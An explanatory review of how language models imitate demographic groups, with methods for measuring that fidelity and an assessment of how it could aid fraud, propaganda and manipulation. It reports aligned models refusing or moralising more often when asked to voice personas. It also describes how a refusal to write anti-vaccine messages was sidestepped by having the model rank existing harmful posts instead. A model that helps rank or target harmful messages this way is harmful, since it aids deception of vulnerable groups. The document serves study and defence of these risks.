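# Misuse of demographically faithful language models for fraud, persuasion and social manipulation

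## How language models imitate population groups and why that invites misuse

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. If a user first describes a person to it (an age, a home state, a political party), its answers shift towards those that such people give. Survey researchers value this because surveying real people is slow and expensive. The same shift could help someone find out which false message a group is most likely to believe, or write as a member of the group in order to deceive it.

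People tried to simulate population groups by computer about sixty years before language models could imitate them. In 1959 Ed Greenfield, an American advertising man, founded the Simulmatics Corporation to win the White House back for the Democratic Party with a computer simulation of the electorate. Its "People Machine" drew on surveys of more than 100,000 voters, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018), and divided them into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". Staff could test a campaign position on each type. Bunk's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, an excerpt from a magazine article by the historian Jill Lepore, reproduces the company's own sales example, in which a strong civil rights speech in the Deep South might lose 2 to 3 per cent of the vote in Southern states that the Democrats would carry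 anyway, but gain half a per cent in some crucial Northern state.

It is doubtful that any of this changed any votes. Simulmatics produced three reports for John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, but GPB's *If Then*, a review of Lepore's book about the company, reports her finding that Kennedy's advisers already took much of the advice for granted, such as that he should confront anti-Catholic prejudice openly. Kennedy's press secretary denied that the campaign had used the machine. Simulmatics still claimed credit for the victory, and went bankrupt in 1970. *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015) reports that many later simulations of political decisions credit the project as their starting point, so it probably influenced scholars more than voters. Newton Minow, an adviser to the previous Democratic nominee, had written in 1959 that such a thing "cannot work" and was immoral.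 For decades the moral question had mostly little practical importance because the machine was weak. Lepore attributed that weakness to scarce data, weak models and slow computers, and language models have changed all of that.

### From predicting text to answering as a group

A language model assigns a probability $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$ to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could follow the tokens already there. The program picks one of the likelier tokens partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. If "come" is replaced with "eat", "bananas" becomes likelier than "home". Supplying text in advance to steer what follows is called conditioning, and that text can be more substantial than a single verb.

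Argyle and colleagues, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, conditioned a model on people. They took GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and wrote a short first-person backstory for each real participant in several American surveys, filling in a template with that participant's own answers. One of the backstories begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican", and goes on to a young, upper-class white man. It ends with a request for four words that typically describe supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3 supplied liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. When the backstory described an old, poor, liberal white woman who was a strong Democrat, the same request produced liberal, young, female and poor. Nobody had retrained or altered the model in between. (Each list is a single random draw, and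 another run could have given different words, which is why the researchers compared thousands of lists and did not lean on any one of them.)

They call the property behind this algorithmic fidelity, which is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. They proposed four criteria for it.

- Readers cannot tell the model's responses from parallel human ones.
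- Readers can infer from a response the key traits in the backstory that produced it.
- Responses follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
- Responses show the same links between ideas, demographics and behaviour that human data show.

They set no numerical pass mark for any of these, and asked instead for repeated support across different groups, measures and sources of data.

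The idea was new in its treatment of bias. Argyle and colleagues argued that a language model contains many biases, for and against the same groups, and that each is held by some group of people. Researchers had long known that models absorb prejudice from their training text, but most discussion treated it as one overall slant to reduce. A model with a single slant could imitate only the people who share it, whereas one that has absorbed how conservatives and liberals write about each other holds detailed information about both, which the right backstory will draw out.

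From there it is a short step to a simulated audience, a set of model-generated respondents standing in for a population, which Argyle and colleagues call a "silicon sample". Write $V$ for a vote and $B$ for a backstory. The share of a population that votes a given way is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

Backstories $P(B)$ drawn from the model itself would reflect the people who write on the internet, who do not resemble the electorate. So the researchers took $P(B)$ from a nationally representative survey and used the model only to estimate $P(V \mid B)$, how a person with each backstory would vote. The calculation does not require the population to be an electorate, so anyone with a customer list or a file of leaked records could use that instead of the survey. The method is also inexpensive. Generating the word lists for their first study cost the team $29.

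The result then depends on whether $P(V \mid B)$ is right. Argyle and colleagues did not claim that a model can simulate a specific individual. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) argues that today's simulators overreach as Simulmatics did, and that they recover a group's average but flatten the differences among its members, though Dahiya works for a company that sells a rival product.

### The early warnings

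Concern about misuse predates the term algorithmic fidelity. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) is a catalogue of 21 risks by researchers mostly at the AI company DeepMind. They considered a model trained further on one person's past messages. Such a model could impersonate that person. A scammer could also test statements on it and send the real victim only the one that drew the wanted reply. They compared this to the way attackers fool a neural network whose workings they cannot see, by building a similar network, finding out what fools it and trying that on the original.

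Their evidence was thin, so they marked the risk as "anticipated" rather than "observed". The closest precedent they could offer was a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, whose dialogue program planned its messages by simulating how the conversation might continue. They noted that mass email already costs almost nothing, so a model would hardly make it cheaper. But a model might make the text more convincing and keep up a conversation for several rounds before a human criminal has to step in.

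Weidinger and colleagues had individuals in mind, and to simulate an individual an attacker needs that person's messages. To simulate a group, an attacker needs only a backstory, which anyone can write in a few lines. Near the end of their 2023 paper in *Political Analysis*, Argyle and colleagues briefly warned that people could use models of such fidelity to "target human groups for misinformation, manipulation, fraud". They thought it inevitable that some private actors would put the models to bad ends, but they did not test any form of misuse.

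Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, reviewed thirteen systems that imitate groups and collected the risks that the underlying studies had named. Most of these were failures that a better model would make less often: stereotypes, invented facts and poor accuracy for minorities. Misuse, which their table lists for six of the thirteen systems, remains a risk as models improve. Simmons and Hare describe it as a risk of the "success case", because a fraudster would want a model that can imitate a group.

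Making a model more accurate about people can also make it more dangerous to them, contrary to a common assumption in AI safety work. A developer who corrects a model's caricature of elderly immigrants does them a service, but also gives anyone who wants to cheat them a more realistic way to practice. This argument has a limit, because abusers need only as much fidelity as their task requires, and different tasks require different kinds.

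### Three uses of fidelity

A simulated audience can be used to choose the most effective message, which is the service Simulmatics sold. Someone writes several versions, tries each on the simulated audience and keeps the one that does best. The model has to predict reactions well enough to rank the versions as real people would, though it can overrate them all by the same amount. The original evidence for algorithmic fidelity does not cover reactions to messages. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 describe partisans, report votes and fill in missing survey answers, but they did not test whether showing the simulated respondents a message changed their answers. A later test did this with anti-vaccination messages.

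Tailoring, which political campaigners call microtargeting, means changing a message to suit the recipient's traits. To be useful for this, a model must accurately predict how groups differ. Simmons and Hare report that Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT exaggerated these differences. A model that does this will recommend separate messages for the young and the old where a single message would have worked as well on both.

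To pass as a member of a group, a model only has to produce text that a reader would believe, or a survey firm's checks would accept, as the work of a retired farmer or a first-time mother. It doesn't have to predict how anyone will react. The portrayal may not even need to be accurate, since a stereotype could convince a reader who shares it. Weidinger and colleagues thought that false "majority opinions" were arguably the biggest disinformation risk from language models, and pointed to the automated comments that swamped an American consultation on internet regulation in 2017, three years before GPT-3.

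An assessor therefore has to test these abilities separately. A model that imitates a farmer's writing flawlessly may be very bad at predicting which letter a farmer would answer, and no single fidelity score will show that difference.

### Persuasion, manipulation and fraud

A simulated audience is not in itself abusive, and people often use one for ordinary persuasion, which changes beliefs or actions by giving reasons that a person can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's judgement, through deception or a known vulnerability such as a recent bereavement. Fraud is deliberate deception for gain, in which the victim gives up money, data or access because they believe something false.

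A health service is persuading when it uses a simulated audience to find the clearest wording for a leaflet. A lender is manipulating when it uses the same audience to learn which customers panic at a deadline, and then invents deadlines for them. A criminal is committing fraud when they use it to polish a fake bank letter.

Misuse can be hard to distinguish from legitimate use. An influence operation (a covert, organised attempt to shape public opinion) may attribute good arguments to invented people. Readers can check the arguments, but not who is making them or how many people really agree. The user's intent may also be unclear from the request to the model. Weidinger and colleagues note that someone who asks for an email in the voice of a famous journalist may want it for entertainment or for a scam, and that telling the two apart can require a lot of context.

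Keeping the categories separate matters most when weighing evidence. An experiment in which a chatbot uses relevant facts to change people's minds about a tax is evidence about persuasion, but very weak evidence that the same chatbot could get them to send money to a stranger.

### Reading the numbers

Experiments on influence usually report a treatment effect, the average change in an outcome that a message or conversation causes. Researchers randomly choose who receives the message, then subtract the average outcome among those who did not receive it (the control group) from the average among those who did. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise similar, apart from chance differences, so the message is the most likely explanation for a large difference in outcomes.

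Suppose that 50 per cent of a control group that gets no letter book a vaccination, compared with 54 per cent of people who get a standard letter and 55 per cent of people whose letter matches their age and occupation. The tailored letter has a treatment effect of 5 percentage points, the difference between 55 and 50 per cent. The gain from tailoring is 1 point, because a tailored letter should be compared with the best standard letter. The rise from 50 to 55 per cent is also a 10 per cent increase, so a reader who confuses percentage points with per cent will think the effect is twice as large as it is.

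Correlation measures how closely two sets of values move together. It runs from −1, where one falls as steadily as the other rises, through 0, where there is no such pattern, to 1, where they rise in step. A high correlation does not mean that the values are equal, as Argyle and colleagues' vote predictions show. Among GPT-3's simulated voters, the Republican share was 39.1 per cent for 2012, against 40.4 per cent among the real respondents. For 2020 the figures were 47.2 and 41.2 per cent. The error grew from 1.3 points to 6, yet the correlation between simulated and real votes (in a version of the measure meant for either-or answers) rose from 0.90 to 0.94. The 6-point error would matter to a pollster, but someone who only wants to know which voters lean which way could ignore it, except among independents. Their 2020 correlation was 0.02, which made the simulation close to useless for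 the voters whom a campaign would arguably most like to move.

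## Checking how faithfully a model represents a group

An assessor should choose which group and which questions to test based on the suspected misuse. A model that predicts very well how retired Republicans vote may still predict very badly how they react to a text message about an unpaid road toll. The assessor needs real answers from members of the group, preferably to questions whose results were not online when the developer trained the model, because otherwise the model may be repeating those results. The assessor then writes a persona for each real respondent, asks the model the same questions in the same words, and compares the two sets of answers.

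Simulated and real answers can match in some ways and not in others. The averages may match while the spread of answers around them does not. Both may match while the simulated people hold combinations of views that real people never hold. A simulation that gets all of this right may still assign the answers to the wrong individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark for simulated survey answers, scores individuals, whole populations and subgroups separately because a single overall score would hide the failures. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 studies that used simulated respondents and found that 35 had checked averages and nothing more demanding.

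### The original evidence

Argyle and colleagues' study of GPT-3 is still the best case for high fidelity. They hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 four-word descriptions of a political party, some written by people and some by GPT-3. The judges took GPT-3's lists to be human almost as often as the human ones, at 61.2 per cent against 61.7. They were worse at guessing the writer's party from GPT-3's lists, getting 52.8 per cent right against 60.1 for the human lists, when blind guessing would have scored 33.

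GPT-3 predicted the votes of strong partisans much more accurately than those of independents. For the 2020 election, its predictions were right for 97 per cent of strong partisans, 82 per cent of weak partisans and 53 per cent of independents. In a harder test, the researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's survey answers and had it predict the twelfth. They measured the links between answers with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (the answers are unrelated) to 1 (one answer determines the other). GPT-3's values differed from the human ones by only 0.026 on average, but positive and negative errors cancel out in this average.

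American party politics is about the easiest subject for showing differences between groups, so a model's success there is poor evidence that it captures groups' attitudes to banks or vaccines. *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), explains that a model's errors may be larger for some kinds of people or scenarios than for others, so even a small average error can badly distort a comparison between groups. The post recommends collecting some human answers for each new study and using them to correct the simulated ones.

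### Matching the average, missing the spread

Suppose members of a group answer a question on a five-point scale, and a model conditioned on that group answers it too.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Both averages are exactly 3, so a check of averages finds nothing wrong. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

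$$0.1\cdot 4 + 0.2\cdot 1 + 0.4\cdot 0 + 0.2\cdot 1 + 0.1\cdot 4 = 1.2$$

for the humans, and only $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$ for the model. Two thirds of the variance has gone, along with everybody who held a strong view.

Researchers often combine errors in the average and the spread into one number, the Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one set of answers into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the distance they move along the scale. Here, 10 per cent of the model's answers have to move from 3 to 1 and another 10 per cent from 3 to 5, so the distance is $0.1\cdot 2 + 0.1\cdot 2 = 0.4$ scale points. Two samples of real people would also differ a little, so the assessor should calculate the distance between two human samples before calling 0.4 large.

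In this example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the model's answers is 58 per cent of the human figure, which is fairly typical. The median percentage across questions was 63, 58 and 49 in three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. It was 99 in the fourth, which consisted of GPT-3's answers to the 2016 election survey, perhaps partly because GPT-3 had undergone little of the later training that teaches models to behave well.

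In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer". Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, but its ratings varied less than people's do. Newer models still have this problem. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents. The averages were moderately accurate, but the responses again varied too little.

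### Respondents who resemble nobody

If someone filled in a fake questionnaire by copying each answer from a different member of the group, every answer would be genuine, but the result might be an atheist who prays daily. Checking one question at a time cannot detect this, so Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole questionnaires of 100 answers. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one and divided it by the distance to the most similar other real person. They used the 95th percentile of the distances, so the score reflects the people whom the simulation covers worst. A fresh sample of real people scores 1.00, and higher scores are worse.

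Six models, conditioned on up to eight demographic traits, scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on American answers to the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the 2024 American National Election Studies. Copying each answer from a random member of the group, as in the fake questionnaire, beat every model with lower scores of 1.16 and 1.25, though the comparison was uneven because this method used the real answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers so that each question had the right distribution, the models did better than the copying method. They still did worse than a standard statistical model that also used the links between pairs of questions. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4, scored about the same as the copying method on the election survey.

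This seems to contradict the close match in Cramér's V that Argyle and colleagues reported, but the tasks were very different. GPT-3 was given eleven real answers and had to supply one more, whereas the newer models had to generate nearly the whole person. Some kept producing the same few typical people, while others produced combinations of answers that are rare or absent among humans.

### Whether the persona changes anything

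A model can score well on average while making little use of the persona, if most groups answer a question in much the same way. A simple check is to swap the persona and measure how far the model's answers move towards the new group's. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, did this with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and with real answers from 169 groups in Pew Research Center surveys, each defined by two traits such as race and religion. The model's answers were about 0.37 away from the new group's real answers, and replacing the entire identity in the prompt reduced that error by only about 0.004, or under 2 per cent. On one question, the real gap between adults under 30 and those aged 50 to 64 was 11 percentage points, but the swap changed the model's answer by only 1.7 points.

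A version of Mistral that its developer had trained to follow instructions did little better, at 3.9 per cent. Both are small models, and the result does not hold for every model and question, since GPT-3's votes changed a great deal with the party in the backstory. Robbani also found that the model's internal activity arranged the groups roughly as their real opinions do, with a correlation of up to 0.63. Estimates read directly from that activity were 21 to 31 per cent closer to the survey results than the model's own answers were. A model that answers prompts poorly may therefore still hold better information about a group, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to extract it. For now they would gain little by doing so, because guessing the average of other groups' real answers to the same question worked better still.

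A model can understate or exaggerate the differences between groups. Mistral-7B understated them, whereas the ChatGPT study by Bisbee and colleagues found exaggeration. An assessor can tell which error is present by computing eta-squared, the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups, separately for the human and the simulated answers. It is 0 if knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer, and 1 if the group fully determines it. The model has understated group differences if its eta-squared is lower than the human one, and exaggerated them if it is higher.

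Models can also make the people within a group seem too alike, which researchers call flattening. According to *StereoTales* (2026), a comparison with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities found that models misportray and flatten groups even when they match the average. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites several studies in which accuracy or variation may be lower for older people, historically disadvantaged groups and others who are poorly represented on the internet. Lam and colleagues report that an earlier study in Singapore found the highest accuracy for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas.

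Accuracy also depends on the size of the group. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a test by the polling firm Verasight, in which simulated answers about Donald Trump and voting intention missed the real figures by 4 to 23 percentage points. The average error for the main demographic subgroups was about 8 points, but it reached 15 for Black respondents on one question and 30 for Pacific Islanders. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a reason to publish such numbers, but they fit the rest of the evidence. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models against a large American election survey and also found weak results for subgroups, as well as severe sensitivity to prompt wording. A check that uses only one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a group faithfully.

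### Predicting particular people

A fraudster may care less about a group than about one person on a list. Digital twins are meant to simulate individuals, and their headline results look strong. Ahn and colleagues report that Park and colleagues simulated about 1,000 people from sources that included two-hour interviews, and that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people did two weeks later. For the Twin-2K-500 dataset, 2,058 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that the dataset's twins were 71.7 per cent accurate.

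A program can score well on this kind of accuracy without using any information about the person. In the five-point example, a program that answered 3 for everybody would be wrong by 0.8 points on average. The scale spans 4 points, so the usual formula would give the program an accuracy of 80 per cent.

Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real and the simulated answers, so that the model got no credit for predicting the average. They then measured how much of the remaining difference between people the model explained. It explained between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent in four datasets, and predicting the average for everybody was more accurate in all four. When participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61 per cent of the variation between them had persisted, so there was much more to explain than passing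 moods, which no model could predict.

Richer personas helped only a little. In one dataset, a model with no personal information explained 0.1 per cent of the differences between people. It explained 2.2 per cent with demographics and 4.4 per cent with each person's full record of earlier surveys. An ordinary regression that used the same records, and was trained on other people's answers to the question, explained 9 per cent. Someone who has real response data may therefore do better with regression than with a digital twin. Politics was again an exception, as the model in Twin-2K-500 captured far more about individuals on questions about support for policies than on other questions.

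Twins can reproduce an average effect while revealing almost nothing about which people account for it. Wang and colleagues used the Twin-2K-500 twins to repeat 12 classic experiments on judgement. In one experiment, on how framing a choice alters decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among humans and 0.94 among the twins. Yet within each version of the choice, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. In a test of the sunk-cost effect (the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it), the twins' average moved in the opposite direction from the humans'.

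In *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, Venkat, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present a free website for running surveys on digital twins. They expect that later versions might charge around a cent per simulated respondent. Cost will not stop anyone from misusing digital twins, but inaccuracy might, since some of the people who build them call their record so far "mixed".

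### Training on real answers

Developers can raise fidelity by training a model on people's actual answers. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. They trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

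The researchers converted every answer scale to run from 0 to 1 and measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the human answers. Before training, the better of their two models had a distance of 0.205, no closer than if it had made every answer equally likely (0.203). Training cut this by 26 per cent to 0.151, which was 13 per cent better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Because of random variation in the human data, the lowest distance a model could practically reach was about 0.125, so training closed roughly two thirds of the gap. For the smaller model, training also reduced the difference between the demographic groups it simulated best and worst by 10.6 per cent.

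The same training lowered accuracy for individuals, from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent. The five-point example shows how this can happen. A model that drew its answers at random from the right distribution would have a perfect Wasserstein distance of 0, but its accuracy would be 70 per cent, against 80 for always answering 3. A different training method, which contrasts different people's answers to the same question, raised individual accuracy to 74 per cent but improved the distribution less. Ahn and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in digital twins. Training on human answers widened the spread in one dataset from 63 to 93 per cent of the human figure, but the model lost more than half of what it had learned about how particular people answer particular questions.

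For misuse, the improvement in matching the distribution of a group's responses probably matters more than the decline in predicting individual ones, because a simulated audience has to resemble the group as a whole. Kolluri and colleagues published their data and models, so anyone can build on them. Improvement was greatest, at 71 per cent, when the model had already been trained on responses to other versions of the same experiment. An organisation that has tested some messages on real people is therefore better placed than a newcomer to simulate responses to new ones.

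### How alignment training affects fidelity

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a "base model". Most then give it alignment training, which teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. These two aims conflict when a user asks the model to simulate a group with ugly views, because a model trained never to express contempt cannot faithfully imitate contemptuous people.

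Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared base and aligned versions of six open-weight models. They described a persona who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, and had the model give that persona's opinion of it. Base models refused 2 per cent of the time and aligned models up to ten times as often. When both versions received the same prompt, about 40 per cent of the aligned models' responses moralised about the opinion, compared with 1 per cent of the base models'. A third of the personas disliked the group. About a third of the base models' responses contained something negative, but only 9 per cent of the aligned models' did, even with clearer instructions.

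A second test, in which the researchers repeated the four-word descriptions of the parties, gave a different result. The models almost never refused. The base models wrote more negative lists than real people did, but alignment overcorrected, making the lists less negative than people's. The aligned models mostly followed the task better, however, and all but one came closer than their base versions to human lists in how clearly the words revealed the writer's party. Lyman and colleagues concluded that neither type of model is always more faithful.

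Alignment training gives patchy protection against misuse. Its strongest effect is to suppress open hostility, which would hinder a propagandist who wants to mimic extremists. It would probably do less to stop a fraudster whose persona is a trusting pensioner with no offensive opinions. It also doesn't prevent misuse of the base versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### How much fidelity a misuser needs

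Suppose that 12, 9 and 5 per cent of a group would believe three versions of a false rumour, and that a model predicts 40, 31 and 18 per cent. These estimates are too inaccurate for a pollster to use, but they rank the versions correctly, so a propagandist could still use them to choose which version to spread.

Some evidence suggests that models predict which of two results will be higher more often than they predict the size of the difference. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) repeated a study in which people judged the accuracy of political headlines with or without feedback from an AI. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues used, the average human and simulated answers to 133 questions correlated at 0.77. But survey questions differ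 from each other much more than two drafts of one message do, so a model that can tell popular opinions from unpopular ones may still be useless for choosing between drafts. Only tests on harmful messages themselves can show whether a model can do that.

Flattening is a bigger obstacle to fraud than to propaganda. A campaign to shift opinion can aim at the typical member of a group, whom models simulate best. A mass fraud can make money even if nearly everyone ignores it, so the criminal is interested in the rare person who replies. In the five-point example, 10 per cent of the humans answered 5 and none of the simulated people did. If that answer meant "I would certainly call the number", the simulation would have left out the most likely victims.

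None of this hinders someone who only wants to pass as a member of the group, since in 2022 GPT-3 could already write short lists that readers accepted as human-written.

### Harm from low fidelity

A model that represents a group poorly can harm people even when nobody misuses it. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper by Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, compared how 193 people and five open-weight models rated 50 identity groups. The models rated marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more harshly than the people did, and rated white, heterosexual, cisgender men more favourably. The gap between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline for variation within the human ratings. The study tested what models say about groups, and a model might do better when it answers as a member of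 one. But a user who asks for a character from one of the marginalised groups may well get the stereotype.

Protective work can go wrong in the same way. A bank might test its fraud warnings on simulated customers because that is cheaper than recruiting real ones. If the model portrays every 80-year-old as confused, the bank may write warnings that insult most of its older customers, who then stop reading them. If it portrays them all as cautious, the bank may conclude that they need no warning.

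## Testing whether simulated audiences can identify harmful messages

Someone who wants to spread the most harmful of several messages has to predict how each would affect its readers. A simulated audience lets them do this without testing the messages on real people. The model answers a survey question both as people who have seen the message and as people who haven't, and the difference between the two average answers is the predicted treatment effect. A model that answers ordinary survey questions accurately may still predict this effect incorrectly.

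### Predicting the results of real experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer tested such predictions in a study that *Nature* published in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

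The team gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a description of a hypothetical American and had it estimate how that person would answer a question after reading a message. Real participants had read the same message and answered the same question. The team repeated this for a representative range of people and for each version of the message, then subtracted one version's average answer from another's, as they would with human data.

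The predicted effects closely matched the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across a slightly different set of 476 effects. GPT-4's training data might have included the results of some experiments, so the researchers also tested unpublished studies that could not have been in that data and found a correlation of 0.90. The correlation for unpublished studies also remained high in the *Nature* version, so memorization can't be the main explanation for the match.

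The team also asked people to forecast the results. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled human forecasts, a demanding standard because pooling cancels out many individual mistakes. Writing about the study in The Conversation, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. An experienced propagandist would therefore probably get more out of the model than a beginner. Predictions from prominent open-weight models also correlated highly with the real effects, so making such forecasts doesn't require an OpenAI account.

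GPT-4 consistently predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones. This could badly mislead a health department deciding whether a leaflet was worth printing, but it would not change how the model ranked several leaflets.

The correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence about choosing between messages than it may appear, because it pools effects from experiments on many topics, and some treatments are obviously stronger than others.

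| | Real effects (points) | Predicted effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20, 21, 22 | 42, 41, 40 |
| Second experiment | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 2 |

The correlation across all six messages is 0.99, even though the model ranked the messages within each experiment in exactly the reverse order. The correlation is high only because the model correctly predicted larger effects in the first experiment, which covered a subject on which people are easily persuaded. Its predictions would not help someone choose between six drafts on the same subject.

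Megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments on the same outcome, come closer to the task. One might test dozens of ways to encourage people to get a flu jab, for example. The *Nature* study included 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. GPT-4's correlations were lower for these, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. In the preprint, the correlation for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, was 0.33. The drop in accuracy is unsurprising because treatments designed for the same purpose tend to have similar effects, and experts find them hard to rank too.

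### Evidence from newer models and field experiments

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a more recent test suggests that models have become quite accurate at predicting treatment effects. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on 889 treatment effects from 39 papers reporting preregistered studies, whose results came out in 2026, after the models' training had ended. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, and its forecasts were much better than guessing that every treatment has no effect, or that each has the average effect of the others.

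For a yes-or-no outcome on which people are evenly split, the median error of 0.054 standard deviations is 2.7 percentage points. An error of that size would be small enough for forecasting whether a job training scheme works, but it's large if rival messages differ by only a point or so, unless the model errs by a similar amount on all of them. The average error was 0.093 standard deviations, well above the median, so some forecasts must have missed by a lot.

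*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, the model chose between the true conclusion, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Because the researchers had removed effect sizes from the conclusions, the result shows that a model can often predict the direction of an effect, but provides little evidence that it can predict which of two effective messages will have the larger effect.

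When Chen and colleagues repeated each question several times, the model was almost always right about 71 per cent of the conclusions and almost always wrong about 18 per cent. Asking again would therefore not have revealed the mistakes. Simulating more people would not have helped either, because every simulated person comes from the same model and shares its errors. The failures tended to involve ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Divisive propaganda is often about these subjects, so its makers may be relying on the model where it is least accurate.

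### Picking out anti-vaccination posts

Because none of these experiments was designed to do harm, Ashokkumar and her colleagues also tested misuse directly. In the preprint, they asked GPT-4 to write messages that would discourage people from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. It refused, but it did predict how existing Facebook posts would affect people's intention to get vaccinated. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with the posts' measured effects. The five posts it ranked as most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points.

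The *Nature* version keeps this test. The researchers also surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw. The researchers used their archives to examine several of these uses and risks, including misuse.

GPT-4's refusal gave very little protection here because the posts already existed. A propagandist can write messages, copy them or generate them with a model that has weaker safeguards, and then use a model with stronger safeguards to choose between them. Bickley concludes that safeguards may have to cover ranking, optimising and targeting harmful material as well as writing it, which is the idea behind second-order guardrails.

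The preprint also gives a much higher correlation of 0.96, after a correction for noise. Each post's measured effect is partly chance, since it depends on which people happened to see that post, and no model can predict chance. The usual correction is

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{R}},$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the measurements, the share of the variance in the posts' measured effects that reflects real differences between them. Going from 0.49 to 0.96 requires $\sqrt{R}$ to be about 0.51, and so $R$ to be about 0.26. Only about a quarter of the variance was real, in other words, and the rest was noise.

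Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the raw correlation. With 90 posts, for example, a measured correlation of 0.49 could plausibly be anything from about 0.32 to 0.63. The same correction turns these limits into 0.62 and 1.24, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. It is reasonable to believe that GPT-4 ranked the posts well, but 0.96 is not a precise figure. It also comes from a single subject that people had been arguing about online for years before the test.

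The 2.77 points are the total effect of the five posts, including the harm that five randomly chosen posts would have done. Chance probably did not inflate this figure, because the researchers chose the posts using GPT-4's predictions, which were made without the measured effects. If they had chosen the posts with the worst measured effects, they would have included some that looked harmful only by chance.

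### What better selection is worth

A simple formula, which animal breeders use to predict how much a herd will improve, gives the benefit of choosing well:

$$G = r \times \sigma \times i.$$

$G$ is the expected gain over choosing messages at random, $r$ is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true effects among the candidate messages. The selection intensity $i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen messages would beat the average if the ranking were perfect, and it depends on how selective the chooser is.

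With a perfect ranking, the gain would be $\sigma \times i$. With an imperfect one, a message predicted to be one standard deviation above the average will actually be only $r$ standard deviations above it, on average, so the gain shrinks to $r \times \sigma \times i$. This assumes that the predicted and actual effects both have roughly bell-shaped distributions. GPT-4's doubling of every effect does not enter the formula.

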